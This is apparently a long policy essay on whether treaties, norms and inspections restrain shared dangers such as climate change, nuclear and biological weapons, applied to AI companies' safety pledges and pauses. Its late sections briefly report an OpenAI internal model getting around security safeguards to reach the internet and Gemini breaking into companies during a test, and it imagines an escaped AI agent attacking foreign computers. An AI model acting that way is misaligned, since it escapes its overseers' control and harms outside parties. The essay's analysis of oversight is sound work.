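Trust in a government also helps only if the government gives good advice. When leaders play down a danger, people who trust them may take fewer precautions than people who ignore them. The same could happen at an AI company if staff completely trust managers who are wrong about a system.

### When citizens are willing and leaders are not

In the survey by Andre and colleagues, 89 percent of people wanted their government to do more about global warming. Yet the Global Carbon Project estimates that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024. Some people who want more action would probably object to paying for it, but emissions also remain high for reasons that have less to do with what citizens want.

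Politicians may not know what the public thinks. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) asked senior staff in the US Congress to estimate their constituents' opinions on several issues, including limits on carbon emissions. The staff were often badly wrong, and those who relied more on business groups were less accurate. Correcting ordinary people's beliefs about each other would do little to correct these errors among staff.

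Companies that gain from a risk also have more reason to fight over it than any one citizen does. Stern's example is the American coal and oil interests that helped organise opposition to climate science. Governments face Olson's free-rider problem too, and treaties exist partly to solve it.

AI precautions depend even more directly on a few decision-makers. Billions of people can each cut their own emissions a little, but they can't test an AI system before its release or delay that release. Even strong public support for caution can affect those decisions only through laws, customers, investors or employees. A poll showing support for slower development is therefore weak evidence about how careful companies will be, unless companies would lose business or politicians would lose votes by ignoring the public.

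## Judging whether states keep agreements about shared dangers

No world government can make a state sign a treaty or punish it for breaking one, so states choose whether to join and then whether to comply (Barrett 1999). Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, has worked out which treaties could survive under these conditions. He calls them self-enforcing agreements, meaning that each party prefers to keep them even though no outside authority compels it to.

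### An agreement nobody wants to leave

Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. To see why, suppose each of 100 countries can cut its pollution once, at a cost to itself of 2.5 and a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. A country that cuts alone loses 1.5, but if all 100 cut, each gains 97.5.

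| Countries that cut | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 99 |
| 100 | 97.5 | – |

Only a group of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing to cut, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider wants to join, because it gets 3 by staying out and would get only 1.5 as the fourth member.

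In a larger group, a country gains by leaving. A country that leaves the full group of 100 gets 99 instead of 97.5, because the others still do better by continuing to cut. They could threaten to stop cutting if anyone left, but nobody would believe the threat, because each of them would lose 96.5 to punish a country for gaining 1.5.

The group of three produces only 3 percent of what full cooperation would. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) note in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that, with this ratio of cost to benefit, the stable group has three members however many countries there are. Raising the cost of a cut from 2.5 to 90.5 would increase the stable group to 91 members, but full cooperation would then be worth only 9.5 to each country. A large membership can therefore mean that there was little to gain from cooperating.

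The same group of three would achieve more if there were fewer countries. With five countries instead of 100, the group would produce 60 percent of the possible gain, unless either of the two countries outside it could cause a catastrophe by itself.

In this example, a country in any group larger than three gains 1.5 by leaving. If every government valued keeping its word at more than 1.5, all 100 could cooperate and gain 97.5 each. A fairly weak norm could therefore protect a very large benefit, provided that nearly every government held it. Governments that cooperate only while others do might start leaving once a few others had left.

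### Using trade to change the sum

A penalty can have the same effect as a norm. Suppose each member of the group restricts trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.05 per member. With 10 members, an outsider loses 0.5, which is less than the 1.5 it saves by staying out. With more than 30 members, it loses more than 1.5 and is better off joining. Countries that would not join a small group then hurry to join a large one, and if they all join, nobody has to restrict trade.

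The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, and banned trade in them between members and non-members. It came into force only after enough large users had ratified it. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the treaty and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research showing that, because of the trade ban, countries that joined early caused others to join.

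The ban was only one reason the treaty succeeded. American officials had estimated that phasing out CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the cost, even if no other country did the same. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public and the Chinese authorities acted. Because countries had so many other reasons to comply, it is hard to find anything that only a norm could explain.

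The economist William Nordhaus has proposed using trade in the same way against climate change. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) describes a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. He estimated the effects on the United States, in billions of dollars a year, if other rich countries had joined and the carbon price were $25 a ton.

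| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

A tariff on countries outside the agreement makes joining clearly better for the United States, which would otherwise do better by letting others cut emissions. Of the benefit of joining, $36.7 billion comes from tariffs on countries that are still outside. That money would disappear if everyone joined, but joining would still be worth $7.4 billion more than staying out.

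Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions under 44 combinations of tariff and carbon price. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, small tariffs brought in most or all regions, but at $100 some stayed out even when the tariff was 10 percent. With medium tariffs, a target of $100 led to a lower average carbon price than a target of $50, because many countries preferred to pay the tariff. An AI agreement that required very burdensome precautions could likewise achieve less than a modest one.

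The simulations assume that countries outside the club don't retaliate with tariffs. Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to forbid retaliation, but Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep a promise not to retaliate. If countries can retaliate, linking trade to climate policy can at best create an assurance game, in which countries join only if they expect enough others to join.

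In a laboratory test of this idea, players voted on whether to link the two issues. A single vote was enough in one version, while the other required a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. Players linked the issues less often when they needed a majority, but linking was more likely to succeed and they earned more overall. Countries that want to penalise outsiders should therefore probably wait until they have enough partners.

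### Do treaties change what states do?

The theory suggests that treaties without penalties will do little. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records for evidence from every field they could. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers, then combined the results of 82 of them. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security mostly did not.

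Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, the lead author reports in an article for Democracy Without Borders. This matters for AI because governments agree much more easily on reporting than on penalties.

The finding on enforcement doesn't necessarily count against norms. The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties, and shaming works only on a government that cares what others think of it. Hoffman and colleagues also conclude that successful treaties work through "socialization and normative processes" more than through slow legal ones. This conclusion is less certain than their finding about which treaties worked,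 because they combined measurements of outcomes, which can't directly show why officials acted.

Countries can also enforce trade treaties in a way that they can't enforce safety treaties. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a country can respond to a partner's higher tariffs by raising its own against that partner alone. Countries can't respond to air pollution by polluting only the offender's air. The success of trade agreements is therefore weak evidence that states would keep an agreement to protect everyone from dangerous AI.

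A more basic difficulty is that states may join treaties that only require what they would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996, in reply to scholars who had noticed that states usually comply with treaties and concluded that enforcement wasn't very important. Suppose several countries each plan to have 100 missiles and sign a treaty that allows 110. All will comply, but the treaty will have changed nothing. Downs and his co-authors proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. They argued that deeper agreements need more enforcement.

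In Nordhaus's simplest model, countries that considered only their own interests would together still make about 12 percent of the ideal emissions cuts, because large countries suffer some of the damage they cause. Every country would comply with a treaty that required only this baseline, but the treaty would not reduce emissions any further.

Comparing members with non-members doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 80 of 100 states don't want a certain weapon and sign a treaty against it, while the other 20 refuse to sign and 10 of them build it. Half of the non-members would then have the weapon and none of the members would, even though the treaty had stopped nobody. To find the treaty's effect, we would have to know what the members had been planning to do.

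### Is there a taboo on nuclear weapons?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no treaty that the nuclear powers have joined bans them from doing so in every case. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this restraint. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although neither could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. She finds that American leaders increasingly thought of using these weapons as unacceptable and not just unwise. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would have to be destroyed, which suggests that they already felt constrained by it.

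Leaders could also have had practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons. In Korea and Vietnam, American leaders had to consider how the Soviet Union and China would react. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, the top American general, ordered a study of nuclear options. He later wrote that it would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage one armoured division spread out in the desert. If the weapons were of so little use, leaders could have rejected them without a taboo.

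Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to separate the two explanations in a survey experiment published in 2013. They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with either nuclear or conventional weapons. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about 51 percent preferred the nuclear strike. Those who opposed a nuclear strike seemed to worry mainly that it might encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

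People's aversion to nuclear weapons was real, because someone without it would have had no reason to avoid them when both strikes were equally effective. But people stopped acting on it as soon as doing so required a sacrifice.

In a survey published in 2017, Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which the president could either continue an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

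| What bombing the city would involve | Share who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|
| A nuclear bomb that kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| A nuclear bomb that kills 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Conventional bombs that kill 100,000 civilians | 67% |

The first and last rows differ mainly in the type of weapon, so the gap of about 11 points is a rough measure of the taboo's effect. The effect is noticeable, but far too small to stop a majority from supporting the nuclear strike.

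Later studies have qualified these results but not overturned them. In 2020 Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran survey and found that support for bombing depended partly on whether the questions made people think about the laws of war. In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also support a nuclear strike if it worked better than the alternatives, so the weakness of the public taboo isn't limited to the United States.

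The surveys measure what ordinary people would prefer, but officials decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly studied records of war games that American officials played during the Cold War, and reported in 2018 that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. An official might privately favour a nuclear strike but not propose one because she expects her colleagues to be horrified. To test for this kind of norm, researchers would have to ask officials what they think their colleagues and foreign governments would accept.

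The most useful result for AI is that support depended strongly on military advantage. A company or government might sincerely object to releasing a dangerous system when a safer one works equally well, but its restraint would tell us little about what it would do if the dangerous one were twice as effective.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder test of a norm because it has no inspectors, so a state could break the rules with little risk of being caught. The treaty came into force in 1975 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty and was one of the three governments responsible for keeping its text, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people.

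In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected that the anthrax came from a biological weapons programme, but they learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

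The norm affected what Soviet leaders said in public but didn't stop the programme. They might have behaved more cautiously if they had believed the Americans were complying, but some Soviet officials assumed the United States was cheating too. Neither side had inspectors who could correct such a belief.

American compliance isn't strong evidence for the norm either. President Nixon ended the US programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. His advisers thought that biological weapons were unreliable on the battlefield and that the United States, with its nuclear weapons, didn't need them. Most other members probably never wanted the weapons. High compliance means little if few states were tempted, as with the scientists who paused their own experiments. The norm may have held back some of the states that were tempted, but weapons that governments decided not to build leave almost no evidence.

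The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and provides for inspections of civilian nuclear sites. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu examined whether the treaty had helped limit their spread. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to commit to treaties in general. After adjusting for this, they found that members were less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons.

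This is better evidence than a plain count of members that complied, because it partly answers the objection by Downs and his colleagues. But a government that joins most treaties could still have private reasons for wanting or not wanting a bomb. Members also faced inspections and the threat of sanctions, and many relied on the United States to defend them. The treaty may well have worked, but Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison can't show how much of its effect came from a norm.

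### When inspection is itself a danger

Inspections can uncover secret cheating, but states often refuse them even when they have no wish to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this refusal by what else inspections can reveal. An inspector who checks that a military base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. The inspected state must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that its rival would do better by using the information against it.

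Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught. Inspections will deter it if they have more than a 50 percent chance of catching it. If it would gain 40 and still lose 10, the chance has to be above 80 percent. If the most thorough inspections it can safely allow have a 70 percent chance of catching it, the two sides can make an agreement in the first case but not the second, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

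One implication is that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. Inspectors could look everywhere, and the other side would start to respond as soon as the state began to cheat. A strong temptation to cheat therefore blocks an agreement only when inspections would also endanger the inspected state by revealing other information.

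Coe and Vaynman compare several negotiations and find that whether states needed inspectors depended on how much they could learn from outside, through spies and satellites.

| What states wanted to limit | Could rivals check from outside? | Would inspections endanger the inspected state? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, they took years to build and were hard to hide | Not needed | Treaties |
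| Armies and air forces in the same period | No, civilian factories and reservists could switch quickly | Yes, Britain feared exposing its weakness | No agreement |
| Long-range missiles in SALT I (1972) | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Agreement |
| Mobile medium-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Yes, under "anytime anywhere" inspections | No agreement |
| The same missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, with redesigned inspections | Treaty |
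| Iraq's weapons after 1991 | No | Yes, the regime feared a coup | No lasting agreement, then war |

The change in the fifth row is the most encouraging, because negotiators made inspections safer. The Americans gave up their demand to inspect any site and proposed close monitoring of a single missile factory. They developed a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger. The new inspections might miss some violations, but they could catch enough for both sides to accept the treaty.

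Iraq shows how states can misread each other. It had stopped its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping his enemies at home.

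They find that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places such as Saddam's palaces and the offices of his security service. This fits their explanation, but the same security service was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so an Iraq that was still hiding them might have obstructed the same visits. Their claim that the war would have been avoided if inspections had been safe for Iraq is harder to accept, because the United States was also trying to remove Saddam.

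The trade-off is worst when a weapon is small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, and when the places inspectors need to see contain other secrets. Advanced AI fits most of this description. A data centre is large, but its computers can run a harmless business service or train a dangerous system. An inspector who could tell the difference might also learn how to copy a company's methods. American and Chinese officials discussing AI would have good reason to worry about this even if both sides meant to comply.

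Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could help: a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, better technology for checking from outside, and more open societies. Both sides have to trust a neutral inspector, and as Iraq showed, one side's spies can destroy that trust. Coe and Vaynman also mention that between the world wars, governments could have banned all motor vehicles to make tanks easy to spot, if they had been willing to accept the enormous sacrifice. A ban on all large AI training would likewise be easier to check than a ban on only dangerous training, but developers would lose far more.

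Catching a violation helps only if somebody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute critical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The treaty on medium-range missiles gives this some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it didn't leave until 2019. Wolfsthal (2020) is more positive about arms control, arguing in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements probably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Both could be right, since a treaty can slow an arms race for decades and still fail to deal with a state determined to cheat.

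### What norms added to interest and enforcement

To isolate the effect of a norm, we need cases in which a state kept a rule even though it could have gained by breaking it and was unlikely to be punished, but there are few clear examples.

| Agreement or practice | Other reasons to comply | What the norm probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Health benefits, cheap substitutes, payments, trade ban | Little that the other reasons don't explain |
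| Not using nuclear weapons | Fear of retaliation or precedent, limited military use | Some restraint, mostly among officials |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Doubts about the weapons' value | Public denial in the Soviet case, unknown restraint elsewhere |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections, sanctions, protection by allies | An unknown part of a real effect |
| US–Soviet missile treaties | Lower costs, satellites, inspections, fear of a new arms race | No effect that can be separated from shared interest |

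The last row depends on how one explains the treaties. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance over other countries. If so, they had a selfish reason to keep their agreements, and their compliance is weak evidence that either felt bound by a norm.

The non-use of nuclear weapons provides the best evidence that a norm mattered by itself, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest evidence that a norm can fail when nobody can check compliance. The two cases differ in how visible a violation is, as well as in the strength of the norm. The whole world would know within hours if a state used a nuclear weapon, while the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for almost two decades. Precautions inside an AI company are much more like the Soviet case, because outsiders can't easily see whether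 they are being followed.

Norms may be more useful for getting states to punish others than for making them behave well unprompted. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that considers a tariff unfair is more likely to retaliate, and members that expect retaliation may never impose the tariff. If most countries accept that outsiders are breaking a reasonable rule, the penalty becomes easier to impose and the threat easier to believe. In the example with 100 countries, a shared sense that the penalty was fair could sustain the agreement even if no government felt a duty to cut its own pollution.

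## Examining what AI developers and governments have done

Outsiders can't easily see what precautions an AI company takes, so they tend to judge companies by their promises. A promise is useful evidence only if we know exactly what the company promised, who could check that it complied, what it had to give up to comply, and whether it did.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets its conditions. OpenAI has not yet had to give anything up to keep the promise, and nobody can show that it has broken it, so even this striking promise reveals little about how OpenAI would act.

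### How companies kept their early pledges

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies agreed, for example, to test powerful models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

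The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 percent.

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke a promise. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. This matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Companies averaged 17 percent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 got zero, but these scores are better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how secure their weights are. Companies have good reason not to tell thieves how they guard their models, and some of the signatories hardly develop models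 at all. The low average would otherwise be surprising after the chemical industry's record, because guarding weights also protects the company.

High scores are hard to interpret too. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before it made the commitments, so part of its 83 percent may reflect things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment and whether they changed their behaviour because of it.

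At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework by February 2025 defining the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed, including a few from China, but only about a dozen had published a framework by the end of 2025. Musk's company xAI had only a draft by the February deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety report until weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise, which Google denied.

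We can check whether a company published a document on time. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, grades companies on their wider safety record. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, three of them Chinese, got a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. The institute relies heavily on what companies disclose, so its grades share some of the weaknesses of the White House scores.

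### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have also made their safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

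In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company may still have to delay a dangerous system while it has a significant lead, but it no longer promises to pause without one.

These companies are now openly conditional cooperators. This is an improvement in one respect, because rivals may not believe a company that promises to stop regardless of what they do. But conditional cooperators can lead each other to cooperate less, and a single developer that never promised anything could give the others a reason to relax their own commitments.

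Anthropic's rule resembles the behaviour of the leader in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, which can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose a company is two months ahead but needs three months to make its next system safe. Under a rule like Anthropic's, it could proceed after two months with the work unfinished. The company also has to estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. If it overestimates those models, it will stop being careful too soon.

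Someone also has to judge whether the company's safety case is any good. METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research. In May, METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially.

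### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

In July 2026, signatories of an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which quotes the letter, takes "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down, and the letter did not commit any company to doing so.

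OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year, with backing from an international agency that could inspect them. It added that companies could voluntarily start doing some of what such an agency might require. More than three years later, developers have not agreed on a yearly limit.

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter because Anthropic offered to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI then made the same commitment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind xAI's models, supported his call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

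Companies seem to have only partly kept their promise to admit evaluators, which is much harder than supporting an essay. Mowshowitz writes that they have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full "employee-like access" that Amodei described, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Arms inspectors face the same problem when states want to protect military secrets.

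METR was already investigating Anthropic when the essay appeared. Its researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On 5 November they reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

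Anthropic was probably speeding up while Amodei, its chief executive, was calling for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that the company had finished training three unreleased models since the summer, the last of them in September or October. This is consistent with Amodei's appeal, because he was asking all developers to slow down together, and a developer in an assurance game may keep racing until it expects the others to stop. But it means his essay can't be taken as evidence that Anthropic was holding back.

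METR's figures could be too high, because the index behind them covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But anyone who looked only at released models would probably have underestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's published estimate for one released model was 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 on the same index partly because it included newer, unreleased models.

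Other researchers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger.

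His argument is plausible, but Anthropic was also deciding how much the public could learn about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. That pilot was about the danger from AI agents inside the companies. Companies may be much less open about how fast they are progressing and why. Outsiders would need this information to verify a slowdown.

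The findings also bear on Anthropic's policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If a company decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold, the threshold may not restrain it when stopping would be expensive.

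### What the delays amounted to

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to announce a large pause after Amodei's September essay. That month, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 28 September, it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

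In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and its models' alignment (how well their behaviour fits human values and intentions). He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by January. He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

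Six weeks is also small compared with the acceleration METR measured. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and improved its models at 1.9 times the old rate in the other 46, it would still make about 1.7 times as much progress as in a year at the old rate. To bring its yearly progress back to the old level, it would have to stop for about 25 weeks.

The delay may still make the next model safer, depending on how Anthropic uses the time. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said Anthropic had moved people to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But we can't tell from the count how serious the issues were, or whether Anthropic would have fixed them without the delay.

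Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it to help improve later ones. Amodei recommended a law that would require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint he thinks Anthropic can exercise if its rivals face the same rule.

The length of the wait matters because new models have been arriving quickly. If Anthropic finishes one every six weeks, its researchers will have each model for about four weeks before the next is ready. With a 60-day wait, the next model would be finished before they could use the current one. Either way, they could keep using older models, so research would slow but not stop. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, so it could avoid the wait by deciding that a model doesn't.

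Google, Meta and xAI have allowed different degrees of scrutiny. Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models early in 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but xAI did not take part. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. This evidence doesn't show whether Google, Meta or xAI trained any model later than planned. Chinese developers are even harder to judge. A few signed the Seoul commitments, but their low grades in the safety index could reflect poor disclosure as well as poor precautions.

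### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to control and monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

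The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, though they promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Like the chemical industry's codes, the Accord mainly covers what companies should set up, not how safe their products have to become.

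The Accord is not an agreement to slow down either. Trump and Huang signed it after rejecting Amodei's call for a slowdown, so signing it isn't evidence that a company intends to develop AI more slowly.

### Talks between the United States and China

A few days earlier, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American government said the dialogue would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both parts of the agreement but said only that it respected the American wording for the name.

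The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also left unclear which incidents the two governments would report and what they would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement. These details would determine whether the channel helps in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the Chinese government would need to know quickly that the attack wasn't deliberate. But the American government might have to reveal a weakness in one of its leading companies to explain what had happened.

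Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has suggested that the US-China talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These are sensible subjects to start with because both governments would benefit from preventing such dangers. But neither has promised to limit AI development, and cooperation on these dangers would be weak evidence that either would give up an advantage over the other.

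### What the public wants

Americans seem to favour more caution than companies and politicians have shown. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64 percent thought that nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it.

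Both polls predate the 2026 incidents, so they may understate current concern. They also don't show how many people would support slowing down if China didn't slow down too. Companies have more reason to take voters' views seriously if those views lead to laws. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

### How OpenAI answered Amodei

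Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raise them as safety methods and people's abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before its models passed each threshold. They also said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

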